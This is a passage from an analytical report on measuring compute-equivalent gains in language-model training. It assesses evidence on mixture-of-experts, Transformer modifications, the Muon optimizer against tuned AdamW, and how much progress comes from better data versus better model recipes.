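The Transformer is a better example of a gain that grows with compute, but its advantage was already visible in small experiments. Researchers may be able to extrapolate such gains to larger models. Josephson partly accepts a similar argument by Tom Davidson, but points out that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of advanced chips. On that view, companies with more compute still have an advantage in research, but they don't need frontier-sized runs to find large gains.

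### Mixture-of-experts: 2, 7 or 11

Mixture-of-experts is more likely to be compute-dependent, and published estimates of its value differ widely. It replaces a feed-forward layer with many smaller networks (experts) and sends each token through only a few of them. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test it because it is difficult to implement and measure at small scale. Instead, they took a value of at most 2 from earlier comparisons. These included one that found slightly less than 2 and another in which ordinary models needed about twice as much compute for similar performance.

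Sanderson and colleagues estimate that mixture-of-experts gives a gain of 7 to 11 times. The 7 is the training speedup Google reported for its Switch Transformer over an ordinary model with the same computation per token. The 11 comes from dividing the chip-hours used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B by those used for DeepSeek-V3. Those two models also differed in chips, data and many other methods, so the ratio is weak evidence for the effect of mixture-of-experts alone.

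Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the most systematic evidence in *Towards Greater Leverage*. They trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, and tuned the learning rate and batch size for both mixture-of-experts and dense models before comparing them. The gain from mixture-of-experts rose with compute and as the share of experts used for each token fell. For a design that uses 3.1% of its experts per token, their formula predicts a more than sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP.

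To check the prediction, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which each token uses 0.85 billion, and an ordinary model with 6.1 billion, both on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute. This is good evidence that a constant value of 2 is too low for recent designs at large scale, but it doesn't show that 2 was wrong for older ones. The FLOP count also doesn't reflect memory use, which is higher for the mixture-of-experts model because it has nearly three times as many parameters.

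### Tests with more than a billion parameters

Newer experiments test changes to recipes that are already good. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, trained a modern baseline with 1.2 billion parameters and 19 modified versions of it, each on 23 billion tokens with the same settings. They compared the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks. Three runs of the baseline showed that differences of less than about half a percentage point could be due to chance.

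Six changes appeared to help, six appeared to hurt, and seven made no clear difference. Only two improvements remained significant after a correction for the number of changes tested. Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, raised the score by 0.9 points, and HybridNorm, which mixes pre-norm and post-norm, raised it by 0.7. These results are somewhat fragile because the estimate of chance variation comes from only three runs.

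At 3 billion parameters, HybridNorm failed in all three attempts, each time between steps 2,800 and 3,500. Seven other promising changes still beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points, but their ranking changed. Softpick fell from first place to sixth. All seven comparisons use a single baseline run, so an unusually poor result from that run would make every change look better than it is.

The researchers deliberately didn't tune the settings for each change. This keeps the comparison simple but may penalize changes that need a different learning rate. Still, the results are similar to those of a 2021 study by Narang and colleagues, who tested more than 40 changes on a smaller model and found that most didn't help. *Parameter Golf* (2026), a study of a contest to train good models under a fixed constraint, describes a pattern in such work where changes look promising in isolation but not when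 added to an already competitive recipe.

Zhao and colleagues also found that replacing the usual attention weights with a sigmoid function raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered the average benchmark score by 16 points. A compute-equivalent gain based on loss would have made this change look much less harmful than it was.

Developers now use compute-equivalent gains to choose recipes for large models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token. The company tested every proposed change on a series of smaller models with about 0.3 to 6 billion active parameters. It then calculated each change's compute-equivalent gain from a scaling law fitted to the baseline.

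Reflection AI found that a gain had to exceed 5% to stand out from noise, and that models with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters gave little useful information. Gundlach et al. and Sanderson et al. ran all their experiments on models below that size. The larger gains they measured may well be real, but differences such as 9% for RMSNorm are weak evidence about large models. Reflection AI also periodically combined many accepted changes and trained the next larger model with all of them, to find interactions before the final run.

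### Useful changes with little or no measured gain

A compute-equivalent gain can't capture a change's effect on stability. HybridNorm looked like one of the best changes at 1.2 billion parameters but ruined the run at 3 billion. Conversely, a change that prevents failures has no measurable gain in small models that never fail, and an infinite gain in a large model that can't train without it. A more useful estimate would count the compute that failures waste. If a developer would otherwise lose 10% of its training compute to failed runs, preventing them is worth a factor of 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

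Large recipes contain many such changes. Reflection AI normalizes both the input and output of each layer, rescales the running total as it passes through the network, and adds gates that suppress extreme values in attention. The company says it made these choices for stability and does not report a separate efficiency gain for them.

A stability fix can also make another gain possible. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model whose developers used scaling laws to predict the best learning rate. At that rate, the experts' outputs grew out of control, so the developers added a penalty on them. Tested separately, the new learning rate might look harmful and the penalty useless, although the two work well together. Yandex tested its data, architecture and hyperparameters in sequence, with 2 trillion training tokens per run, but the credit each step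 gets in such a test depends on the order.

Other changes help with long texts. In Reflection AI's model, five of every six attention layers cover only the previous 512 tokens, which saves memory and computation. The sixth covers the whole text and uses no position encoding. The developers also kept some adjustable parameters in the normalization of attention. Removing them would have limited extreme values more strictly, but it made the model worse at handling texts longer than those in training. An experiment with 128-token passages, like Gundlach and colleagues', can't measure any of these benefits.

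FlashAttention saves time instead of operations. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, it cut training from 106 to 83 minutes for the smaller model and from 484 to 320 minutes for the larger one. The larger model trained 1.5 times as fast, but the compute-equivalent gain was exactly 1. A developer who rents chips by the hour could have used the time saved to train for 50% more steps.

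## The Muon optimizer: how much speedup survives a tuned baseline

Muon is an optimizer, the rule that updates a model's parameters. It dates from 2024, and developers have since used it for models with trillions of parameters. Its value has been hard to measure, even though replacing the optimizer leaves the architecture and the data unchanged. Estimates of its compute-equivalent gain over AdamW, the long-standing default, range from about 1.1 to 2, and the dispute is largely about how well each research group tuned the two optimizers.

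### From gradients to updates

Each batch produces a gradient, a list of how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased. The simplest optimizer multiplies the gradient by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the parameters. But some parameters have far larger gradients than others, and no single learning rate suits them all.

AdamW deals with this by keeping two running averages for every parameter w, one of its gradient (m) and one of its squared gradient (v). At each step it makes the change

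w ← w − η · m/(√v + ε) − η · λ · w

Here η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v gives all parameters steps of similar size. The last term is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly toward zero, with a strength set by λ.

AdamW treats each parameter separately, although most parameters in a Transformer belong to matrices that act as a unit. Any matrix update is a sum of directions, each with its own strength, and usually a few strong directions dominate. Muon keeps a running average of the gradient, as AdamW does, but then sets the strengths of all its directions to about 1. This step, called orthogonalization, replaces the matrix UΣVᵀ with UVᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths. One explanation for why this helps is that the weak directions contain things the model still has to learn.

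Calculating the directions exactly would be slow, so Muon applies a polynomial to the whole matrix five times. Each round changes every strength s to

3.4445·s − 4.7750·s³ + 2.0315·s⁵

Over five steps, a direction with a strength of 0.1 goes to 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71. One that starts at 0.01 ends at 0.70. The tenfold difference in strength nearly disappears, which is accurate enough in practice.

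For an m × m matrix, the five rounds take about 30m³ operations. The ordinary training step takes 6m²B operations on the same matrix, where B is the number of tokens in the batch, so Muon's overhead is 5m/B. For Meta's Llama 3 405B, with m = 16,384 and batches of 16 million tokens, the overhead would be 0.5%.

### Claims of a twofold gain

Keller Jordan and colleagues released Muon in 2024, and it soon became part of the record-setting recipes for training a small GPT-2-style model quickly. In *Muon optimizer*, the public code repository, Jordan reports that Muon improves sample efficiency (loss reached per token of training text) by more than 30% and adds less than 3% to running time. Muon applies only to the matrices inside the network, so a Muon run still uses AdamW for the embeddings, the output layer and some smaller parts.

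*Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, later made a larger claim, that Muon was about twice as compute-efficient as AdamW. Moonshot had added weight decay and adjusted the size of Muon's updates so that it would work on large models without new tuning. This is convenient for developers but risky as a basis for comparison, because settings that two optimizers share may suit one much better than the other.

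Mehta, Dandekar and colleagues (2025), in *Muon*, found almost the same gain in models with 17.5 million to 203 million parameters. Muon reached the target loss with 48–52% of AdamW's FLOP. But for the largest model, the 48% figure compares Muon on a mixture-of-experts design with AdamW on a plain one. When both used the same architecture, Muon needed 52–53% of AdamW's FLOP.

This estimate has bigger problems. Mehta and colleagues say little about how they tuned AdamW. They also write that Muon consistently needs 10–15% fewer tokens than AdamW, which would be a gain of only 1.11x to 1.18x. For two runs of the same model, FLOP are almost proportional to tokens, so the two figures can't describe the same comparison.

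The twofold figure has lasted anyway. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) still cited it in June 2026 as an established result.

### Tuning all the optimizers

Weak baselines are an old problem in this field. An earlier optimizer, LAMB, was supposed to beat Adam, AdamW's predecessor, when batches were very large. *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021) tuned Adam properly and got a lower pretraining loss than LAMB's at one of those batch sizes (1.277 versus 1.342).

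In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) checked newer claims for the same problem, many of which were for a speedup of exactly 2x. Several of the papers had taken their AdamW settings from GPT-3's published recipe. For a model with about 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimizer no better than AdamW could therefore have shown a twofold speedup over this baseline if its inventors had tuned its learning rate.

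They then tuned AdamW and ten alternatives separately. They varied one setting at a time, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and cycled through the settings until nothing improved. In one example, doubling AdamW's warmup and halving its batch size lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.263. With an exponent of 0.09 and an irreducible loss of 1.9, as in the Transformer fits described earlier, that is equivalent to a factor of about 1.3 in effective compute, as much as most of the new optimizers offered.

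To calculate the gain, Wen, Hall and colleagues fitted a curve of AdamW's loss against training tokens for each model size. They used the curve to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to match the other optimizer's final loss, then divided that number by the tokens the other optimizer had used. Because both models were the same size, the result is also the ratio of training FLOP, excluding the optimizers' own operations.

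No optimizer tested gave a speedup of much more than 1.4x over tuned AdamW. Muon's speedup was about 1.4x at 130 million parameters, 1.3x at 300 million and 520 million, and 1.1x at 1.2 billion. At the largest size, it made no difference to benchmark scores, which averaged 67.0 for Muon and 67.2 for AdamW. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would fall slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

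The ranking also depended on the amount of data. Muon was the best optimizer at 20 tokens per parameter, but SOAP and Kron, two other optimizers that work on whole matrices, outperformed it at eight times that ratio. The loss curves often crossed late in training as the learning rate fell, so comparing optimizers partway through a run can give the wrong ranking.

### Why the gain might fade, and why it might not

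The fall in speedup from 1.4x to 1.1x matters more than either number, because a gain that disappears at a billion parameters is useless to a frontier developer. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that the gain doesn't fade and that researchers had transferred settings from small models to large ones incorrectly.

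Their rule for the learning rate is designed so that one update changes a layer's output by the same amount in wide and narrow models. Under AdamW, every entry of the update has about the same size, and each output adds up one contribution per input. Doubling the number of inputs therefore doubles the change, so the learning rate should be inversely proportional to width. Muon's orthogonalization already limits how far the update can stretch any input, so its learning rate should grow with the square root of the ratio of outputs to inputs. That ratio stays the same when both dimensions of a hidden layer grow by the same factor.

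Qiu and colleagues found that the fraction by which weight decay shrinks the weights at each step, η · λ, should be inversely proportional to width for all the optimizers they tested. With AdamW, the learning rate η already falls with width, so λ can stay the same. With Muon, η stays the same as width grows, so an experimenter who also keeps λ fixed applies too much decay to larger models.

They tuned each optimizer thoroughly on a model with 190 million parameters and used these rules to set up models with up to 1.4 billion. Muon, SOAP and a related optimizer called Shampoo all kept a gain of about 1.4 at every size. When they left the settings unchanged as the models grew, the gains quickly vanished. When they scaled Muon's learning rate and weight decay by the rules that suit AdamW, its gain at 1.4 billion parameters was below 1.1, close to what Wen, Hall and colleagues had found.

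That resemblance doesn't prove that the earlier study made the same mistake. Wen, Hall and colleagues adjusted Muon's learning rate for model size, using a formula fitted to the smaller models. They kept its weight-decay coefficient fixed because one value had been nearly optimal in all the smaller tests. But AdamW was the only optimizer whose extrapolated settings they checked with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues checked all their optimizers at the larger sizes by doubling and halving the learning rate and weight decay, and found no better settings. Their evidence on this point is stronger, but the two experiments aren't directly comparable because Qiu and colleagues used different text and smaller batches (about 0.12 million tokens, compared with at least 0.4 million).

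The disagreement is also small when measured in loss. With the scaling exponent of 0.05 that Qiu and colleagues cite, gains of 1.1× and 1.4× differ by only about 1.2% in loss, and slightly wrong settings can easily raise the loss by that much.

Batch size is another source of disagreement. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), another large comparison, Muon lost to two refined versions of AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues attribute this mainly to that study's very small batches. Large developers use huge batches because they need them to keep all their chips busy. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Khona, Vavre and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA compared the optimizers on models with up to 72 billion parameters. Muon and SOAP beat AdamW at every scale they tried. With batches of up to 100 million tokens, both continued to train well while AdamW got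 worse. This makes a reversal at 7 billion parameters look unlikely under large developers' conditions, though it doesn't show whether the gain is nearer 1.1 or 1.4.

### Hyperball: controlling the size of the weights

Kaiyue Wen, who led the study that found that the gain fades, later helped develop a way to preserve it. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that normalization makes a Transformer's output nearly independent of the overall size of many of its weight matrices, so doubling all the numbers in such a matrix barely changes the output. The matrix's size still matters during training, because an update of a given length changes the direction of a large matrix less than that of a small one. Weight decay limits the matrix's size, so it indirectly controls how fast training proceeds.

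Their method, Hyperball, controls this directly. For a matrix of initial size R, it gives every update a length of η · R, then scales the matrix back to size R. The learning rate η alone then determines how far the matrix turns, and these matrices need no weight decay.

At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball gained 20–30%, compared with about 10% for ordinary Muon. The paper's text describes the 20–30% as an advantage over Muon with weight decay, but its plot shows both gains relative to AdamW. If the plot is right, Hyperball improves on ordinary Muon by a factor of only about 1.09 to 1.18.

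Hyperball's learning rate also needs less retuning as models get deeper. When Wen, Dang and colleagues increased the depth from 4 layers to 512, the best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4 with Hyperball, about 3 with AdamW and about 4 with ordinary Muon. Some of Hyperball's measured gain at large sizes may therefore come from needing less retuning. Developers would benefit from that too, but tuning the other optimizers thoroughly would reduce the gap.

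Estimates for similar methods vary a good deal. *Puro-2B* (2026), which describes a small language model, reports that Hyperball gave a speedup of 1.19 over a Muon baseline with retuned learning rate and weight decay. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports a speedup of 1.58 over Muon at 6 × 10^21 FLOP for Hyperball combined with new rules for transferring settings. The curves behind the second estimate have fitted irreducible losses of 0.85 for the full method, 1.23 for Muon and 1.62 for Hyperball without the new rules. Irreducible loss should depend on the text, not the optimizer, so these curves are a poor guide to runs much larger than the ones measured.

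*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) gives a gain over AdamW of 1.55 (interval 1.49 to 1.63) for ordinary Muon and 2.01 for a version that handles the size and direction of the weights separately. The interval comes from resampling the points on the fitted curves and excludes error from a badly chosen learning rate, which is often much larger in this field.

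| Source | Model size (parameters) | Gain over AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* | Up to 1.5 billion | About 2 |
| Mehta and colleagues | 17.5–203 million | 1.9–2.1 |
| Wen, Hall and colleagues | 130 million | 1.4 |
| Wen, Hall and colleagues | 300–520 million | 1.3 |
| Wen, Hall and colleagues | 1.2 billion | 1.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 190 million–1.4 billion | 1.4 |
| *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* | Up to 810 million active | 1.55 |
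| Wen, Dang and colleagues, with Hyperball | 1.2 billion | 1.2–1.3 |

The best-supported estimate of ordinary Muon's speedup over a carefully tuned AdamW is 1.1x to 1.4x, for models up to about 1.4 billion parameters. A 2x speedup is probably due in part to a weak baseline.

### A 1.52-fold gain that falls to 1.03

*Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) measured how much of a reported gain can come from tuning alone. The study compares two versions of Muon, so it provides no evidence on whether Muon beats AdamW. One version uses constant weight decay, and the other uses scaled weight decay, which weakens as the learning rate falls during training.

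Xin trained small mixture-of-experts models with 1.9 million to 15 million active parameters on a single GPU, using 120 tokens per active parameter. In the first comparison, both versions used the same learning rate and weight decay, taken from a large developer's formula. Scaled decay lowered loss by 0.035 bits per byte of text, equivalent to 1.52 times the compute at the smallest size.

Xin then tuned each version separately, varying the learning rate and its product with the weight decay. The gap shrank to 0.0026 bits per byte (95% interval 0.0018 to 0.0034), a gain of only 1.03. Both versions had been using too much decay; the best product was 0.19 times the original value for constant decay and 0.26 to 0.27 times for scaled decay. Scaled decay weakens during training and applies 73% as much decay in total as constant decay does, so the shared setting hurt it less.

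This explanation fits the main experiment but not all the data. With a different learning-rate schedule, constant decay needed a larger product than scaled decay, and Xin couldn't explain why.

The remaining advantage grew with model size in a simpler search, which varied only the product:

| Active parameters | Gap with shared settings | Gap after tuning | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
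| 1.9 million | 0.0350 | 0.0036 | 10% |
| 3.9 million | 0.0311 | 0.0040 | 13% |
| 15 million | 0.0241 | 0.0051 | 21% |

The surviving share doubled, but this overstates how much the real advantage grew, since the tuned gap grew by only 43%. About half of the doubling comes from the shrinking gap in the first column of results, which mostly measures how unsuitable the shared setting was. If loss converted to compute at the same rate as for the smallest model, the largest model's tuned gap would equal a compute gain of about 1.06x.

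Even that growth is uncertain, because Xin used only one random seed (which fixes the starting parameters and other random choices) for each setting at the two larger sizes. The tuned gap grew by 0.0015, about twice the typical variation between seeds. At the largest size, the estimated best settings for both versions were also outside the range Xin tried. The experiment is good evidence that tuning can create most of a reported gain, but only a hint that scaled decay becomes more useful in larger models.

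Settings predicted from the two smaller sizes were too high for the third by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. Using them would have raised the loss by 0.0014 to 0.0020 bits per byte, a sizeable fraction of the 0.0051 that Xin was trying to measure. Tuning only small models can therefore leave much of the error that tuning was meant to remove.

### Data, time and tuning effort

Even when both optimizers are tuned, which one wins can depend on which resource the researcher measures. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, compared Muon and AdamW on two small language models and two image-classification tasks. They tried 23 settings for each optimizer on each task, then trained with the best setting from five random seeds, the same five for both optimizers.

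| Change in average validation loss with Muon | Equal data | Equal time |
|---|---|---|
| Language, 17.7 million parameters | 3.3% lower | 7.0% higher |
| Language, 33.6 million parameters | 4.5% lower | 3.4% higher |
| Images, balanced classes | 17.0% lower | 19.7% lower |
| Images, unbalanced classes | 22.4% lower | 22.3% lower |

The language figures for equal time show AdamW's advantage. Muon won every comparison when both optimizers used the same amount of data, including all 20 pairs of final test losses, but AdamW won on language for the same running time because Muon processed data at only 34–47% of AdamW's speed. Muon was slower because its optimizer step took 56–70% of the training time, compared with 6–9% for AdamW.

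Most of this slowness is specific to small experiments. The language models used batches of 4,096 tokens. At that batch size, the overhead formula 5m/B gives up to 31% and 47% extra operations in the matrices that Muon updates, compared with 0.5% for a model like Llama 3 405B. The standard code may also process such small matrices inefficiently, though Akhtar and colleagues didn't measure that separately. They warn against applying their timings to large models.

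Muon has a different problem on large models, because developers spread each matrix over many chips. *Dion* (2025), which proposes a rival optimizer, estimates that Muon would add 278 days to a run like Llama 3 405B's for the feed-forward matrices alone. The implementation available at the time repeated the same calculation on many chips, and the theoretical 0.5% doesn't include that repetition. Khona and colleagues have since built a version that gives each chip whole layers to update and hides much of the communication between chips. The added time therefore depends heavily on the software, even when the number of useful operations stays the same.

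Akhtar and colleagues also estimated how much worse each optimizer does with fewer than 23 tuning trials. With one setting picked at random from those they had tried, Muon's average loss over training was 13.7% worse than with its best setting, and AdamW's was 7.5% worse. With five settings to choose from, the gaps fell to 1.7% for Muon and 0.4% for AdamW, so Muon was harder to tune, at least within these ranges.

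Pretraining loss may not be the right measure of success either. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compared models pretrained with Muon and AdamW after fine-tuning, a further round of training for a particular use. With enough pretraining data, the AdamW models did better. Larger models reached this point at fewer tokens per parameter. A developer who chose Muon for its lower pretraining loss might therefore end up with a worse model after fine-tuning.

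### What a fair comparison needs

Both optimizers need the same tuning budget, but not the same settings. An equal number of trials isn't enough, because 20 trials in the wrong range are less useful than five in the right one. If the best value is at the edge of the range, the experimenter has to extend the range and search again. A full search takes too much compute at the largest size. A smaller check, doubling and halving the transferred settings as Qiu and colleagues did, can catch bad ones, provided the experimenter does it for both optimizers.

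Experiments need to compare optimizers at the end of training and at several model sizes, because a gain at one size may not hold at others. They also need more than one ratio of data to parameters, because any fixed ratio will suit one optimizer slightly better. Qiu and colleagues found that the most compute-efficient ratio was 9.6 tokens per parameter for Adam and 7.4 for Muon.

Several seeds are necessary because chance variation between runs can hide a gain as small as 1.1x. Using the same seeds for both optimizers cancels out some of this variation.

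Finally, researchers have to state whether they are counting tokens, FLOP with or without the optimizer's own operations, or hours on particular hardware with particular software. Tuning also uses compute. A gain of 1.1 saves 9% of a training run's compute, and a gain of 1.4 saves 29%. If switching to Muon requires extra tuning that takes 10% of the final run's compute, it cancels the smaller gain the first time a developer uses Muon.

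## Better data or better model recipes: a grid experiment

Researchers who compare optimizers or architectures normally train every model on the same text. This keeps the comparison fair but leaves out gains from better data. Anson Ho writes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that most software progress might come from better data, which would make the usual name, "algorithmic progress", misleading.

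Supporters of this view made a detailed case for it in 2025, pointing to Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. Llama 2's developers trained it mostly on lightly filtered web pages. Qwen3's developers used a larger dataset with a great deal of synthetic mathematics, code and question-answering, which is much closer to the tasks that models are tested on. Llama 2 may well contain more information from old, obscure forum posts, but no benchmark measures this.

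They also argued that the value of data is easy to miss because developers usually change the data and the scale together. Nobody released a model of GPT-4's size trained on GPT-3's data, so people tend to credit scale with whatever the better data contributed. They acknowledged some truly algorithmic advances, mainly in reinforcement learning and to a lesser extent in optimizers such as Muon.

Comparing Qwen3 with Llama 2 can't settle the question, because Qwen3's dataset was bigger as well as better. A cleaner test, which supporters of the argument also proposed, is to train a model on each combination of old or new recipe and old or new dataset, using the same compute each time.

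### Why loss is a poor measure of better data

Such a test needs a score that is fair to both datasets. Loss isn't fair, because it depends on the text used to measure it. If a researcher tests each model on held-out text from its own dataset, the model with the more predictable text gets the lower loss, even if it has learned less. If the researcher tests both models on the same text, the dataset more similar to that text has an advantage. That is why adding Wikipedia and similar text to a training mix could improve a model's WikiText perplexity by as much as nearly four years of ordinary progress would.

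The same problem affects a trend that OpenAI published in November 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines this trend. OpenAI measured the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If OpenAI also began training on more code of a similar kind, some of the acceleration would come from that choice. The loss figures can't separate that effect from a general improvement.

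Studies based on loss therefore can't set an upper limit on the value of data either. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction of past progress fell short of the 22,000-fold total by a factor of about 3.2 in the first version of their paper (6,930-fold) and 6.5 in the latest (3,360-fold). Better data may have contributed more than this missing factor, because all these totals come from loss on particular texts, and better data may improve a model's answers to questions far more than it lowers that loss.

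Loss is a good measure when the data stays the same. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a researcher behind the 2020 scaling laws, calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he also notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ greatly in what they can do. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

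### Seven recipes and seven datasets

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran a much larger version of the proposed test and scored the models on benchmarks instead of loss. They chose one public model recipe and one public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, which gives 49 possible combinations.

The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and differ in optimizers, position encodings, normalization, activation functions, starting parameters and other settings. The oldest dataset is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest is UltraFineWeb, whose developers filtered much broader scrapes of the web with a classifier, a small model trained to predict which text will improve a language model's performance.

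Patel and Han used training budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest budget is enough for a model with about 290 million parameters trained on 5.8 billion tokens. They tuned the learning rate and, because benchmark scores are noisier than loss, trained with several random seeds. The benchmark was OLMES, a suite of ten fairly easy tests, mostly of multiple-choice questions.

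At 10^19 FLOP, better data was worth a factor of 12.0 and better recipes a factor of 3.7. The table also gives the yearly rates these factors imply and the rate Patel and Han report for both kinds of progress combined.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain over six years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Better model recipes | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| The two gains multiplied | 44 | 1.88 |
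| Joint gain | 15 | 1.57 |

The factor of 3.7 tightly limits how much individual findings about models can be worth, at least at this scale. Just two or three findings worth 10% each would account for a gain of 1.24 times a year, compared with about a dozen for the 3 times a year that Ho and colleagues estimated. The experiment's result is also not far from that of Gundlach and colleagues, who tested a smaller set of changes together and got 1.33 or 2.7, depending on the method.

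The joint rate of 1.57 times a year is also slow compared with other estimates. At that rate, the compute needed for a given score halves about every 18 months, whereas other estimates have it halving every eight. Some of the difference arises because the experiment starts from GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, and so leaves out the gain from replacing LSTMs. Its small compute budgets also leave out gains that appear only in larger runs.

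### Scores that add and gains that don't multiply

Patel and Han conclude that data and recipes contribute mostly independently, so a developer doesn't need a particular dataset to benefit from a better recipe. They base this on a model that adds one effect for the recipe and another for the dataset, and explains 88% of the variance in scores.

If the gains in compute were independent in the same way, they would multiply to 44. But a gain of 1.57 times a year compounds to about 15 over six years, a third as much.

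The additive model describes scores and the gains describe compute, so the two don't contradict each other. Additive scores lead to gains that multiply only if every combination's score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope. The invented numbers below show what can happen when the slopes differ.

| Combination | Score at 10^19 FLOP | Points lost with ten times less compute | Compute needed to score 40 (FLOP) | Gain |
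|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old recipe, old data | 40 | 4 | 10^19 | 1 |
| Old recipe, new data | 46 | 6 | 10^18 | 10 |
| New recipe, old data | 43 | 6 | 3.2 × 10^18 | 3.2 |
| New recipe, new data | 49 | 8 | 7.5 × 10^17 | 13 |

In this example, the score gains from the new data and the new recipe add up at every compute budget. At 10^19 FLOP, the new data adds 6 points, the new recipe adds 3, and together they add 9. At 10^18 FLOP, the corresponding gains are 4, 1 and 5 points. But the separate effective-compute gains multiply to 32x, while the joint gain is only 13x, because the new data and recipe together lose points fastest as compute shrinks.

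The result also depends on which combination sets the target score. The table shows how much less compute the new combinations need to match the old one. Measured instead by how much more compute the old combination would need to match the new ones, the gains are 32 for data, 5.6 for the recipe and 178 for both, so the separate gains do multiply to give the joint gain. A joint gain calculated in one direction therefore needn't equal the product of separate gains calculated in the other.

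In the real experiment, the first direction is safer because it stays within the range of the training budgets. To match the 2019 combination at 10^19 FLOP, the 2025 combination would need about 7 × 10^17 FLOP if the joint gain is 15, or 2 × 10^17 if it is 44. In the other direction, the 2019 combination would need 1.5 × 10^20 to 4.4 × 10^20 FLOP to match the 2025 combination at 10^19, far more than the largest run.

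Other choices of reference could also produce a gap. A yearly rate fitted to all seven years can differ from the change between the first and last years, especially if some years in between depart from the trend. A gain averaged over several compute budgets can also differ from the gain at 10^19 FLOP.

The benefits of better data and better recipes may also really overlap. An additive fit that explains 88% of the variance is weak evidence against this. If both kinds of gain build up evenly over the seven years and scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, an overlap large enough to cut the joint gain from 44 to 15 would account for only about 3% of the variance across the grid. This is because most combinations include an old recipe or an old dataset, and the overlap barely affects them. The unexplained 12% could easily include this overlap as well as noise.

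An overlap would shrink both contributions but not change which is larger. With a joint gain of 15, the Shapley rule assigns 7.0 to data and 2.15 to recipes, which preserves the 3.24 ratio that Patel and Han report. That ratio is more reliable than either of the separate gains.

### DataComp-LM: changing only the data

DataComp-LM, a testbed for training datasets, provides evidence from larger models. It has a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, standard training recipes and 53 benchmarks. Participants decide how to filter the pool, remove duplicates and mix in other sources. Since the recipe stays the same, any difference in scores comes from the data.

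The testbed's creators used a classifier to pick out good pages for a baseline dataset, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens. The model scored 64% on MMLU, close to the 66% of Meta's Llama 3 8B, and did about as well as Llama across the 53 benchmarks with 6.6 times less training compute.

The value of the data is probably well below 6.6. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, far more than the best split of compute between model size and training tokens would give, because a small model takes less compute to run. Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted loss formula can be used to correct for this. Assuming the two datasets are equally good, the formula predicts a reducible loss of 0.241 for the DataComp-LM model and 0.205 for Llama 3 8B. With the best split, closing that gap would take about 2.5 times as much compute. On this estimate, better data is worth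 a factor of about 2.5 in compute, and most of the remaining factor comes from Meta's decision to train a small model for so long. The correction is rough because the formula comes from runs with far fewer tokens per parameter and on different text.

A factor of 2.5 is compatible with Patel and Han's 12.0 because they compared new datasets with one from 2019, whereas Meta had already filtered Llama 3's data carefully. DataComp-LM also used fixed recipes, so its results can't show whether a new dataset would work better with a different recipe.

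### Which benchmarks, and which text

One reader of Patel and Han's experiment commented that they should have used perplexity as the metric. Measuring it on a single test text would bring back the problem they were trying to avoid. A better version would measure every model's loss on held-out text from all seven datasets. A dataset would then score well only if it also helped models predict text that its own developers hadn't selected.

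This would be a useful check, because benchmarks favor some datasets too. The classifier behind UltraFineWeb selects text that should improve performance, and researchers usually judge performance with benchmarks much like those in OLMES. Some of the 12-fold gain may therefore come from training text that more closely matches the test questions. That gain is real for a developer who wants a model to answer such questions, but it is weaker evidence of improvement in abilities that the tests don't cover.

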